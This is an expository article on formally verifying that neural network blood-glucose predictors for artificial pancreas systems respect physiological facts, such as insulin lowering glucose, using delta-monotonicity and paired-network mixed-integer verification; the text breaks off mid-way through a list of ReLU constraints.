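# Verifying that neural network models obey known physiological requirements

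## Learned models of the body and how they can contradict physiology

A learned physiological model is a computer model, usually a neural network, that predicts how a patient's body will respond to treatment. Researchers fit it to patient records instead of deriving it from biology. A common example is a network that uses recent glucose readings and insulin doses to predict the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes about 30 or 60 minutes later. Verifying such a model means checking that its predictions agree with known physiological facts, such as that insulin lowers blood glucose, over a whole range of inputs.

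Insulin lowers blood glucose, but a trained network can predict the opposite. Given the same glucose history and a slightly larger insulin dose, it may predict a higher glucose level. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, found such predictions in networks they had trained on clinical-trial data, and they described what could happen if a device that doses insulin automatically used one. When the patient's glucose is low, the device searches for a dose that raises the predicted level. Because the network predicts that more insulin will do this, the device gives insulin to someone who already has too much of it, which can end in coma or death. When glucose is high, the same error can make the search favour less insulin, so the high level persists.

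### Insulin, glucose and the artificial pancreas

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone most tissues need to take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease take insulin and try to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Levels above that range damage the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves, mostly over years. Levels below it, called hypoglycaemia, deprive the brain of fuel and cause harm much faster.

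The insulin comes in two forms. Basal insulin is a small continuous supply that offsets the glucose the liver releases between meals. In records with one entry every five minutes, each basal amount is below 0.1 units. A bolus is a single larger dose. People take a meal bolus to cover food and calculate its size from the carbohydrate they expect to eat. They take a correction bolus, which is usually smaller, to lower glucose that is already high.

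An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin, where it acts after a delay. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan say that the insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the bloodstream and peaks at about 75 minutes. Estimates of how long it acts range from three hours to more than seven.

An artificial pancreas combines a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that typically reports every five minutes, with an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the pump from the readings. Control-IQ, a commercial system, automatically adjusts basal insulin, suspends it when it predicts low glucose, and adds correction boluses, while the user still gives the meal boluses. All of these actions either deliver insulin or pause it. A healthy pancreas also makes glucagon, the hormone that releases glucose from the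 liver, but pumps for everyday use have lacked a supply of it. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, a 2019 survey by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, reports that no shelf-stable form was available for pumps at the time. It compares insulin-only control to driving a car with a sticking accelerator and no brakes. Pausing the pump lets glucose drift back up, because the liver keeps producing it, but cannot remove insulin already under the skin, so the patient has to drink fruit juice to raise glucose quickly.

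Because of the delay, an algorithm that responds only to the present reading tends to dose too late and then too much. Many controllers therefore plan ahead, an approach called model predictive control. At each step the controller tests insulin plans on a prediction model, picks the one that keeps predicted glucose closest to a target, delivers the first part of it, and repeats the search when the next reading arrives. Dutta and colleagues built such a controller around neural networks in 2018. One network used three hours of history to predict the average glucose 30 minutes ahead. Two more predicted a pessimistic low and a pessimistic high, and the controller could only choose plans that kept both within safe limits. In 2,580 simulated runs, glucose was in the target range about 73% of the time.

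The prediction model has a harder task in this arrangement than in an alarm, which only needs a forecast of what will happen if things go on as they are. The controller compares forecasts for doses that nobody has given yet. If the model has the direction of insulin's effect wrong, the search will choose doses based on that error. The limits on the pessimistic forecasts would not reliably prevent this, because the networks that produce those forecasts learn from the same records and can have the same fault.

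### Equations that carry the physiology, and networks that do not

Before anyone trained neural networks for this job, physiologists wrote differential equations. The best known small set is the minimal model that Richard Bergman proposed in 1979, after measuring glucose and insulin in dogs that had received glucose injections. Townsend and Seron (2017), in *Optimality of Unconstrained Pulse Inputs to the Bergman Minimal Model*, work with this version of it:

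- dz/dt = −d·z + d·k·u (insulin under the skin)
- dy/dt = −c·y + c·z (insulin in the blood plasma)
- dx/dt = −a·x + a·b·y (the effect of insulin on glucose uptake)
- dg/dt = −(x + G)·g + w (glucose in the plasma)

Here u is the rate of insulin delivery, g is glucose, w is the glucose arriving from meals and from the liver, G is the uptake that happens without added insulin, and the other letters are positive constants that differ between patients. Raising u puts more insulin under the skin, which raises the insulin in the plasma and then x. Because x multiplies −g in the last equation, a larger x makes glucose leave the blood faster. Townsend and Seron state as part of a theorem that glucose is a strictly monotone function of the insulin input, meaning that it always moves in one direction as the input grows. No choice of positive constants reverses this, so a badly fitted Bergman model will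 get the size of the drop wrong, perhaps very wrong, but will still predict a drop.

Later models follow the body more closely. The Hovorka model describes absorption from the gut and from under the skin, and the Dalla Man model is the core of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing control algorithms. But the added detail makes these models harder to fit to a patient. The Dalla Man model has more than 40 parameters for each patient, some of which may change over time, and it includes quantities that nobody can measure without radioactive tracers. A patient has only a log of noisy glucose readings and pump doses. Exercise and stress are also hard to write into the equations.

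Neural networks are attractive because they can learn directly from that log. A simple network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the function is max(0, z), which returns the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the recorded values. The usual measure of the remaining error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared prediction error, in mg/dL.

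Nothing in that procedure concerns the direction of insulin's effect. The direction is whatever the weights make it, and it need not be the same everywhere. Take an invented network with two ReLU units and one input, the insulin dose I:

predicted glucose = 150 − 10·max(0, I) + 30·max(0, I − 1)

For doses up to one unit of insulin, only the first term is active, and the prediction falls by 10 mg/dL per unit. Above one unit, the second term becomes active, and the prediction rises by 20 mg/dL per unit. Someone who tests only a few small doses will miss this error. Every ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each, so the sign of insulin's effect can change at any border between regions.

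### How a network learns the wrong sign

The invented network is correct for small doses and wrong for large ones, and there is a reason to expect that pattern in real records. People take small boluses mostly to correct a high level, and glucose then falls. They take large ones mostly with food. Kushner and her co-authors set out the consequence in four steps:

1. People commonly take a large bolus just before a meal.
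2. The meal raises their glucose.
3. The bolus is in the network's input, while the meal is missing or unreliable, because pumps log insulin automatically and nothing logs food.
4. The network attributes the rise to the insulin.

The correlation between meals and insulin doses can reverse the sign of the effect a model learns for insulin. Suppose that within the prediction window glucose changes by −β·I + γ·C, where I is the insulin dose, C is the carbohydrate eaten, and β and γ are positive. If the person takes one unit for every ρ grams, then C = ρ·I and the change equals (γρ − β)·I, so a model that sees only I will learn the coefficient γρ − β. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and takes six units of insulin, and over the next hour the meal adds 90 mg/dL while the insulin removes 30. Glucose rises by 60 mg/dL, so the model learns that each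 unit raises it by 10 mg/dL, when each unit actually lowers it by 5.

Timing makes this worse because many networks predict only 30 or 60 minutes ahead, while the fall in glucose from a meal bolus tends to appear 60 to 120 minutes after the dose. The prediction window covers the rise from the meal but ends before much of the fall.

Recording the meals helps only to a limited extent. If C is always exactly ρ·I, adding C to the inputs gives the model two columns with the same information, and infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit equally well, including some with both signs reversed. The relationship is less exact in real records, but those records contain errors. Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a recurrent network on about 1.6 million samples from 18 people who used home-built automated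 insulin systems. The inputs included carbohydrate, which was correlated with large insulin doses (rank correlation 0.32). They estimated what the network had learned with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Insulin correctly lowered predicted glucose roughly an hour after a dose, but its net effect over four hours was to raise it slightly. Carbohydrate incorrectly lowered predicted glucose at around 50 and 95 minutes. SHAP averages over sampled histories and treats the inputs as independent, so these results estimate the network's general tendency and do not show for which particular inputs it goes wrong.

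Emerson and colleagues point to two habits that probably contributed. People treat low glucose with 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting sugar and often don't record it in the device, so the data show glucose recovering without an apparent cause. They also miscount carbohydrate. In one earlier study, patients overestimated it by 40% on average.

Automated insulin systems add a confounder because they give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. High insulin and high glucose therefore appear together in their logs, even if every meal is recorded. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured this in simulated patients under a copy of Control-IQ. The correlation between basal delivery and later glucose was +0.45 in normal operation and −0.93 when they deliberately changed the insulin and held everything else fixed.

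It is hard to say how much each of these mechanisms contributes in a given network. Kushner and colleagues offered the four steps as one pattern that could produce the error. They had dropped the stretches of data with a recorded meal between input and prediction, and the wrong sign still appeared. Meals eaten just before a stretch began or unrecorded snacks could explain this, but their experiment does not separate the two.

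A model could separate the effect of insulin from that of food if its training data included the same meal both with and without a bolus. A simulator can supply such data. In *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023), virtual patients eat an identical sequence of meals twice, once on basal insulin alone and once with mealtime boluses, and the second data set is used to learn the effect of insulin separately. Ordinary patient logs contain few such pairs because people try not to skip boluses.

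### Why test error does not reveal it

Developers normally test a network on records held back from training, which come from the same people with the same habits. In these records, too, large boluses come with meals and glucose rises, so a network that has learned to associate large boluses with rising glucose predicts glucose well. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) state in *PMB-NN* that minimising forecast error does not by itself enforce the expected response to insulin or carbohydrate.

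RMSE can't show whether a network has the direction of insulin's effect right, because it depends only on the network's outputs for inputs that occurred. Finding that direction requires comparing the output for a recorded history with the output for the same history at a different dose. The second history never happened, so there is no recorded value to check its output against. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on a test set while predicting opposite effects of a change in insulin dose.

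Glucose also tends to continue its recent trend, so a model can score well while making almost no use of insulin. Namazi and Shakeri's comparison of forecasters included a linear model whose glucose output cannot, by construction, depend on insulin. In one clinical cohort, its 60-minute RMSE was 23.1 mg/dL, compared with 22.0 for the best model. In the other three, its RMSE was 2 to 5 mg/dL higher than the best model's.

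A model with the wrong physiology can even have the lowest test error. In the comparison by Emerson and colleagues, the unconstrained network had a lower median error than both the Hovorka equations and a hybrid network whose structure fixed the signs of the insulin and carbohydrate effects. The Hovorka parameters were set from body weight instead of being fitted to each person, which puts the equations at a disadvantage. The unconstrained network's lead was largest during low glucose, when unrecorded snacks are most likely. Emerson and colleagues suggest a likely explanation, though they did not test it directly. A model that follows metabolism cannot predict a recovery caused by unrecorded sugar, while an unconstrained model can fit the recovery to whatever inputs are available. If they are right, choosing the model with the lowest error means choosing against the correct sign. *The importance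 of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers typically choose models by accuracy.

Simulating the whole device can also miss such errors. In one set of the 2018 controller experiments, a second network trained on the same patient data simulated the patient. If both networks learned the same wrong sign, this test would not reveal it.

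### Conformance to a scientific fact

RMSE does not measure conformance, which here means agreement between a learned model's input-output behaviour and a stated scientific fact about the body. For glucose, the fact is that more insulin, all else being equal, must not raise the predicted level. The relation between dose and effect is nonlinear and differs from person to person, but its direction is the same in everyone. We can therefore require a network to respect that direction without knowing any of the patient-specific constants that make the equation models so hard to fit.

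Engineers also use "conformance" in an older sense. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* defines it as a measure of distance between the behaviours of two dynamical systems, such as a design model and the product built from it. That kind of conformance requires a trusted reference. A glucose network might track the UVA/Padova simulator closely on average and still reverse the effect of insulin for some inputs, or it might get the direction of the effect right everywhere without matching any simulator.

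Conformance also differs from robustness, which requires that a small change in the input cause only a small change in the output. Research on robustness grew out of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A network whose glucose prediction rises by 0.5 mg/dL for every extra 0.1 units of insulin is robust by most standards, but at every dose it violates the requirement that extra insulin not raise predicted glucose. If the prediction instead fell by 80 mg/dL for the same 0.1 units, the network would meet the requirement but be far from robust. A network can also conform without being accurate. One that always predicts 120 mg/dL, for example, never predicts a rise after insulin.

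Researchers who had been building with learned physiological models raised the question of whether the models conform in this sense. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, who developed the 2018 controller, joined Monal Narasimhamurthy the following year to write *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy et al., 2019), a short paper presented at a conference on computer-aided design. A fuller paper followed in April 2020, in which Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, with Marc Breton of the University of Virginia's Center for Diabetes Technology, applied the idea to networks trained on patients' own records. Networks that are monotone by construction go back at least to the 1990s. But according to the 2020 paper, nobody had yet tested whether data-driven glucose models obey the physiology they are supposed to represent, even though researchers were already proposing them for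 use in artificial pancreases.

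## Writing a physiological fact as a property that can be checked

"More insulin lowers blood glucose" is clear enough in a clinic, but before a program can check it against a network, someone has to specify which insulin dose increases and by how much, when glucose must be lower, and for which patients and histories this should hold. The result is a property, a precise statement about the network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false of that network. A proof can be valid even if the property was badly chosen, so it will not reveal a mistake in the property itself.

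### From a clinical sentence to a formula

Writing a property takes five steps, and the check that Kushner and colleagues ran in 2020 illustrates most of them.

1. State the fact in clinical words. Theirs was that more insulin lowers glucose, all else being equal, which here means the same glucose readings, the same other doses and the same food.
2. Choose the inputs and outputs that express it. Their networks take seven glucose readings and seven insulin entries, one every five minutes over the last half hour, and predict glucose 60 minutes ahead. The extra insulin can go into any of the seven entries, so the one sentence becomes seven properties. A fact about exercise could not become a property of these networks at all, because exercise is not an input.
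3. Fix the input domain, the set of inputs over which the property must hold. Each glucose reading could lie anywhere from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the limits of the sensor, with at most 25 mg/dL between neighbouring readings. The insulin entry under test could take any value from 0 to 5 units. The other six had to stay between 0 and 0.1 units, because two boluses within half an hour would be unusual.
4. Set the thresholds. A claim about direction needs hardly any, but a rate limit or a minimum effect needs a number, and the number needs a source.
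5. Have clinicians review the formula. Few of them read logical notation, so it helps to show them concrete cases that the formula accepts and rejects.

The domain is hard to choose well. In one of the violations that Kushner and colleagues found, glucose falls by 25 mg/dL, rises by 25, and then falls by about 25 four times in a row. The limits above allow this history, although the researchers acknowledge that patients seldom produce one like it. Tighter limits would exclude it but might also exclude histories that do occur. They therefore ran a second check, fixing the glucose readings to one of 10,800 histories from the trial data and letting only the insulin vary. Any violation found this way starts from a real patient's readings, but a proof would cover only those 10,800 histories.

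Claims about whole devices need a domain too. In their 2019 survey of artificial pancreas systems, Kushner and colleagues call this domain a usage scenario, which describes when and how much the person eats and exercises, and how accurately they report this to the device. In one scenario, the person eats a first meal of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate within the first hour, with a bolus up to 15 minutes before or after each meal.

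### Six kinds of requirement

Let F(x, I) be the glucose a network predicts, where I is the insulin dose under test and x is all the other inputs. For networks that predict several future readings at once, F_k is the prediction for k readings ahead, with readings five minutes apart.

A requirement on the direction of an effect compares two predictions that differ in one input:

F(x, I + s) ≤ F(x, I) for every s > 0

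For carbohydrate, the inequality is reversed. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) imposes both inequalities on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a distribution instead of a single value. It does this by constraining the model's parameters during fitting.

The body also limits how fast glucose can change, which gives a bound on neighbouring predictions:

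|F_{k+1}(x, I) − F_k(x, I)| ≤ Δ

Researchers disagree on Δ. Kushner and colleagues treat 5 mg/dL per minute, or 25 mg/dL per reading, as the clinically reasonable limit, and they used 15 to match typical patients. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues wrote requirements for a glucose network trained on simulated patients. They began with 40, a value from the 2019 conformance paper by Narasimhamurthy and colleagues, and later used 20. A forecast that jumps by 30 mg/dL between readings satisfies the limit of 40 but violates the other three.

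An output range limits the prediction itself:

L ≤ F(x, I) ≤ U

For glucose, L and U should be the limits of what the body or the sensor can produce, not of the healthy range. Bagheri and colleagues require the controller to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times. Applied to the prediction model, that requirement would rule out forecasts of the lows that the controller has to prevent. Ranges are also useful for other devices, for example to cap the concentration of a drug or the charge that a neurostimulator delivers.

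Because insulin under the skin acts only after a delay, a dose given now should hardly affect the prediction for the next quarter of an hour. If d is the delay in minutes and ε a small tolerance, this becomes:

|F_k(x, I + s) − F_k(x, I)| ≤ ε whenever 5k < d

Engineers often write requirements about timing in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". One controller requirement in the 2019 survey is that whenever glucose is at or below 70 mg/dL, the pump must deliver nothing until glucose has stayed above 70 for ten minutes. A network with six or twelve outputs doesn't need these operators, because a formula can name each output separately.

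A minimum size of effect strengthens the direction requirement. For some positive number m,

F(x, I) − F(x, I + s) ≥ m·s

so each extra unit of insulin must lower the forecast by at least m mg/dL.

The remaining kind of requirement refers to a second model. If M is a physiological model that we trust, the network must stay within a distance D of it:

|F(x, I) − M(x, I)| < D

This is conformance in the older engineering sense, which *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) proposed as a universal definition. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues applied the idea to learned models of cars, drones and glucose in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022). Their glucose network reads the last ten values each of glucose, insulin and meals and predicts glucose 25 minutes ahead. The trusted model M is a linear time-series model. They forced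 its insulin weights to be negative so that extra insulin always lowers its prediction.

This approach is attractive because M can encode many facts at once, including ones that nobody has written down, and the method needs only samples of M's output. But the network may not respond in the same direction as M. Suppose extra insulin lowers M's prediction by r. The network can be up to D below M before the extra dose and up to D above it afterwards, so its prediction changes by less than 2D − r. A fall is guaranteed only if r is at least 2D. If M falls by 10 mg/dL per unit and D is 5 mg/dL, the bound guarantees the right direction for differences of one unit or more, but not for smaller ones. Sridhar and colleagues tested the direction separately by adding 0.6 to 1.0 units to the insulin in test histories, and some small rises remained.

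### One prediction or two

Bagheri and colleagues expressed the effect of insulin as a limit on a single prediction. In one version, the glucose readings of the past hour lie between 211 and 220 mg/dL, there is no food, and every insulin entry is tiny except one of 5 units. The predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead must then be at most 230 mg/dL.

A network can satisfy this property while ignoring insulin. If it repeats the latest reading, its prediction is at most 220 mg/dL. A network that gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong can satisfy it too. If it predicts the latest reading plus 2 mg/dL for every unit of insulin, five units raise the forecast by 10 mg/dL, from at most 220 to at most 230, and the property still holds.

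A property can also be written so that a good model fails it. Another version allows readings between 212 and 222 and requires a prediction below 220. Suppose a patient's glucose has been steady at 222 and the patient has just taken the 5 units of insulin. Half an hour later, most of that insulin has yet to act, so glucose may well still be at 221, and a network that correctly predicts 221 would violate the property.

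The fact describes the difference that extra insulin makes to glucose, but the property restricts the glucose level itself, which also depends on the starting glucose, its trend, earlier food and the patient's sensitivity. Restricting the property to a narrower set of inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even for a single history, the right threshold is the glucose level the network predicts for that history without the extra insulin. Calculating that threshold requires a second prediction, which turns the property into a comparison between two predictions.

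Single-prediction properties are easier to check with standard verification programs, which may explain their use here. These programs accept limits on the inputs and outputs of one network, while comparing two predictions requires two copies of it. A rate limit or an output range also involves only one prediction.

### Delta-monotonicity

For a smooth function, we could say that insulin never raises the prediction by requiring that the derivative ∂F/∂I is nowhere positive. A ReLU network has corners at which it has no derivative, so Kushner and colleagues use a definition that avoids them. Fix a step size δ > 0. A function F is δ-monotonically decreasing in I over a domain if

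F(x, I + s) ≤ F(x, I)

for every point (x, I) in the domain and every s between 0 and δ for which (x, I + s) also lies in the domain. They chose δ = 0.1 units, about the size of a basal entry.

The invented network from the previous section predicts 150 − 10·max(0, I) + 30·max(0, I − 1). It is δ-monotonically decreasing for doses from 0 to 1 unit but not for doses from 0 to 5 units, since the prediction rises from 140 at 1 unit to 142 at 1.1 units.

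Ordinary monotonicity is the same requirement without the upper limit on s, so it always implies δ-monotonicity. The converse holds if, for each fixed x, the doses in the domain form an unbroken interval. Any larger dose can then be reached from a smaller one in steps of at most δ. No step can raise the prediction, so the prediction at the larger dose cannot be higher than at the smaller one. For example, going from 0 to 5 units takes 50 steps of 0.1. The domain that Kushner and colleagues used satisfies this condition, because the tested entry runs from 0 to 5 without a gap and the limits on glucose do not involve insulin. A proof for δ = 0.1 on that domain therefore also proves ordinary monotonicity in each insulin entry.

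The argument fails if the domain has a gap wider than δ. Suppose the domain is limited to pump entries considered realistic, either basal entries from 0 to 0.1 units or boluses from 1 to 5 units, and a network predicts 150 − 10·I for basal entries and 190 − 10·I for boluses. Within each range, more insulin lowers the prediction, and no step of 0.1 reaches from one range to the other, so the network is δ-monotonically decreasing. Yet it predicts 149 mg/dL for 0.1 units and 180 mg/dL for 1 unit. Training on records in which boluses come with food could produce this error. The remedy is to include the doses in between in the domain, even if patients never take them.

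The check also raises one entry at a time while the others stay at basal levels. This domain excludes histories with two boluses, so a proof would not cover someone who takes a second bolus 20 minutes after the first. A proof that the network is monotone in every entry over a full box of inputs would cover that case, because raising two entries one after the other could not raise the prediction.

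### The eight requirements of Bagheri and colleagues

The most detailed list of physiological requirements for a glucose network comes from Bagheri and colleagues, who drew it from the literature on artificial pancreases. Their network takes one hour of glucose, insulin and meal data in 12 steps and predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes in six steps. In the table, I_i and M_i are the insulin and meal entries, and G_0 to G_5 are the six predictions, from 5 to 30 minutes ahead. The Greek letters are thresholds, and the arrow means "implies".

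| Label | Requirement in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| ML-RQ1.1 | Glucose changes no faster than physiological norms allow | Consecutive glucose values differ by at most Δ |
| ML-RQ1.2 | Meals have a direct effect on glucose | some M_i ≥ β₁ ⇒ some G_j ≥ ρ₁ |
| ML-RQ1.3 | Exercise has an inverse effect on glucose | None, for lack of exercise data |
| ML-RQ1.4 | Within t minutes of a bolus, glucose changes by more than α | I_0 ≥ β₂ ⇒ some later G_j − G_0 ≥ α |
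| ML-RQ1.5 | Glucose starts to rise at a specific time after a meal begins | some M_i ≥ β₃ ⇒ some later G_j − G_0 > 0 |
| ML-RQ1.6 | There is a delay between injecting insulin and disposing of glucose | I_0 ≥ β₄ ⇒ G_5 is from 70 to 180, and each of G_0 to G_4 is at most 70 or at least 180 |
| ML-RQ1.7 | Insulin in the blood peaks after a particular time | Same as ML-RQ1.6 |
| ML-RQ1.8 | Insulin has an inverse effect on glucose | some I_i ≥ β₅ ⇒ some G_j ≤ ρ₂ |

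ML-RQ1.1 matches its description in words if we treat the limit on past readings as part of the domain and the limit on predictions as the claim.

ML-RQ1.2 and ML-RQ1.8 require predicted glucose to reach a certain level, not to rise or fall, and the word "some" weakens them further. After a large insulin dose, only one of the six predictions has to be at or below ρ₂, so a forecast that dips that low at five minutes and then climbs steeply would pass. A correct forecast can also fail ML-RQ1.2, because someone who starts at 75 mg/dL and eats may stay below ρ₁ for half an hour.

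As printed, ML-RQ1.4 appears to require the opposite of what insulin does. G_j − G_0 is positive when glucose rises, so with a positive α the formula requires a rise of at least α after a large dose. A negative α does not fix this, because the formula then holds if even one later prediction has fallen by no more than |α|. To require a fall, the difference should be G_0 − G_j. That still would not separate the effect of insulin from everything else that changes glucose in the same half hour, including a meal. Comparing predictions for two doses, and requiring a minimum difference between them, is closer to the sentence the formula is meant to express.

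ML-RQ1.5 no longer includes the "specific time", since a rise at any later step satisfies it. The formula also ignores insulin. A well-timed bolus can keep glucose steady through a meal, but a network that predicts a flat line in that case violates the formula.

The formula for ML-RQ1.6 requires predicted glucose to be outside the target range, or exactly on its edge, for 25 minutes after the injection and inside the range at 30. A network would violate it by correctly predicting that someone who takes insulin before dinner at 120 mg/dL stays in range throughout. A network that predicts 60 mg/dL for 25 minutes after a large dose and then a recovery to 75 would satisfy it, even though predicted glucose rises after insulin. A clinician shown these two cases would probably reject the formula. The sentence it is meant to express calls for the delay requirement given earlier, under which the first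 few predictions hardly depend on the dose.

The table prints the same formula for ML-RQ1.7, perhaps by mistake. No formula over this network's inputs and outputs could express that requirement directly, because it concerns the concentration of insulin in the blood, which the network neither receives nor predicts. The requirement applies to a model that represents plasma insulin, as the Bergman equations do.

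Bagheri and colleagues first took thresholds from the literature, and the network violated every property. They then tightened the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error, partly to make the properties more likely to hold. A threshold found this way describes what one network does, so a proof that the network satisfies it is weak evidence that the network conforms to physiology. Bagheri and colleagues present the work as preliminary and state that choosing thresholds requires physicians. The sentences in the list are a more useful starting point than the formulas.

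### A model that ignores treatment can pass

The simplest glucose forecast, which Kushner and colleagues used as a baseline, is that glucose will stay at its current level. Its RMSE at 60 minutes was 56 mg/dL, compared with 46 or 47 for their neural networks. They note that it works surprisingly well for forecasts of up to half an hour.

This forecast does not use insulin, so extra insulin changes it by zero, which satisfies "≤". It is monotone and δ-monotone over any domain. It also meets a rate limit, any output range that contains the current reading, and the delay requirement. But it is useless for choosing a dose, because it predicts the same glucose for every insulin plan.

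A model that predicts a very weak response to insulin can be more dangerous than one that predicts none. A controller searches for a dose large enough to bring predicted glucose down to its target. If the model understates the effect of insulin tenfold, the controller will select roughly ten times too much, unless a separate limit stops it. Zhang and colleagues' tests of direction accept a forecast that is "lower or unchanged", so to guard against this danger they also measured the size of the response. When they added two units to the estimate of insulin still active in the body, the median 60-minute forecast of their main model fell by only 0.36 mg/dL. They intended the model for early warnings, where a weak response matters less than it would in a dosing device.

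The minimum-size requirement closes this gap because the baseline forecast violates it for every positive m. The difficulty is finding m. Clinicians already use a related number, insulin sensitivity, which is how much a patient's glucose drops for each unit of insulin. They can estimate it from the total daily dose, according to the 2019 survey. *HAD-Net* (2021), a glucose model that combines a neural network with physiological constraints, keeps its insulin sensitivity factor between 10 and 50, well above zero.

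But insulin sensitivity measures the whole fall in glucose over several hours, and a 60-minute forecast should show only part of it. The physiological equation that Zhang and colleagues trained alongside their network illustrates the difference. Its median coefficient for recordings with basal data is 0.078 mg/dL per minute for each unit of active insulin, and active insulin decays with a time constant of 240 minutes. One unit would therefore lower glucose by about 19 mg/dL in total (0.078 × 240) if nothing counteracted the fall. The equation also includes a term that returns glucose to the patient's usual level, and with that term the fall in the first hour is only about 3 mg/dL. Using the total as m for a 60-minute forecast would therefore require a response about six times too large.

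Such estimates are also unstable. Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation on its own to resampled days of each person's data. In 28% of the recordings with basal data, the standard deviation of the insulin coefficient across refits was at least half its mean. The ranking of participants by insulin response also changed considerably between two recording periods (rank correlation 0.38). Setting m well below the estimate for the least sensitive patient in the intended population is therefore safer. Even a small m rules out a model that ignores insulin, but only a larger m protects against a model that seriously understates insulin's effect. An upper limit on the response is also worth adding, to exclude networks that predict too large a response to small doses.

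One value of m will not suit every input. In a 60-minute forecast, a dose given half an hour ago has had 90 minutes to act and a dose given now has had 60, so each insulin entry needs its own bound. The effect of insulin also depends on the starting glucose level. In the Bergman model, insulin removes glucose at a rate proportional to the glucose present, so the same insulin removes a third as much per minute at 60 mg/dL as at 180. The bound must therefore either grow with glucose or use a constant m chosen for the low end of the domain.

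### Exceptions to the facts

A property must hold for every input in its domain, so a model should not be required to satisfy it if there is even one exception. The direction of insulin's effect has strong support, but some of it is narrower than it looks. The monotonicity theorem that Townsend and Seron state covers only the Bergman model, which omits the body's glucagon and adrenaline responses.

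Because insulin acts with a delay, a strict requirement that more insulin always lower the prediction would be false for the first few minutes after a dose, when none of it has reached the blood. This is a good reason to use "≤" in the formula and to apply the minimum size only to doses that have had time to act. The delay after a meal varies more. According to the 2019 survey, carbohydrate may take as long as five hours to reach its peak in the blood, depending on the food, so a requirement that glucose visibly rise within 30 minutes of eating has exceptions.

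Counter-regulatory hormones are the most serious challenge to the requirement that more insulin must not raise glucose. When glucose falls too low, glucagon makes the liver release its stored glucose. "All else being equal" does not hold this response fixed, because the insulin causes it. In principle, a dose large enough to trigger the response might leave glucose higher some hours later than a smaller dose would. We could restrict the property to short horizons. We could also exclude low glucose readings from the domain, but in a dosing device that would be a mistake, because a wrong sign does the most harm there. Instead, we can keep the requirement at low glucose as a safety rule, even if the physiology has exceptions there, because a model that never predicts a rebound gives the controller no reason to treat low glucose with insulin.

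Exercise, fever and stress change insulin sensitivity, and so change how far glucose falls for each unit of insulin. The minimum size and the rate limit may therefore need different values during and after exercise. If the network has no input for activity, the same thresholds have to allow for all of these states. The claim that exercise lowers glucose (ML-RQ1.3) has weaker support than the claim about insulin. According to the survey, physical activity can lower glucose long after it ends, but the adrenaline response is among the disturbances that can quickly push glucose out of range. A property about exercise would need a domain that specifies the kind and intensity of exercise.

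Patients also differ from one another, and each patient changes with weight, activity and, in children, growth. Bagheri and colleagues mark the parts of their safety argument where the developer has to decide whether it concerns one patient or a population. A population threshold has to suit the least sensitive member, so it will be loose for everyone else. A threshold for one person can be tighter, but someone has to reset it and repeat the check as that person's sensitivity changes, which is unnecessary for the direction requirement.

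## How a verifier proves or refutes that more insulin lowers predicted glucose

The requirement that extra insulin never raise predicted glucose covers infinitely many pairs of inputs, so running the network on examples can refute it but never prove it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a requirement for the whole input domain or find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. For insulin, the verifier searches for the largest rise in predicted glucose that a small extra dose can cause.

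### The paired network

To put this comparison in a form that a single-network verifier accepts, Kushner and colleagues joined two copies of the glucose network into one larger network, a paired network. Both copies receive the same glucose readings and the same insulin entries, except for the entry under test. There, one copy receives the dose I and the other receives I + s, where s lies between 0 and δ. A last unit subtracts the two predictions:

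z = F(x, I + s) − F(x, I)

The verifier then looks for the largest value of z over the input domain. If that value is zero or less, the network is δ-monotonically decreasing in that entry. If it is positive, the input that produces it is a counterexample in which, for the same history, the larger of two doses gives the higher prediction. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the original network once with each dose.

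The verifier doesn't need the exact maximum of z, because an upper bound of zero is also a proof. When s is zero, the two copies are identical and z is zero, so the maximum is at least zero for every network. For a monotone network it is exactly zero, so an upper bound that is even slightly too high doesn't settle whether the network is monotone.

The basic network that Kushner and colleagues checked has 14 inputs and two hidden layers of eight units each. The pair of copies has 32 hidden units and one more input, s.

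### Turning a ReLU unit into linear constraints

The paired network is linear except for its ReLU units, which a mixed-integer linear program can also represent. Such a program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables required to be whole numbers. In *Sherlock*, which describes their verification tool of the same name, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues call this approach a standard way to handle piecewise linear functions.

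Let p be the weighted sum that enters a unit, and y = max(0, p) its output. Suppose p is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is off or on. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ p
- y ≤ u·a
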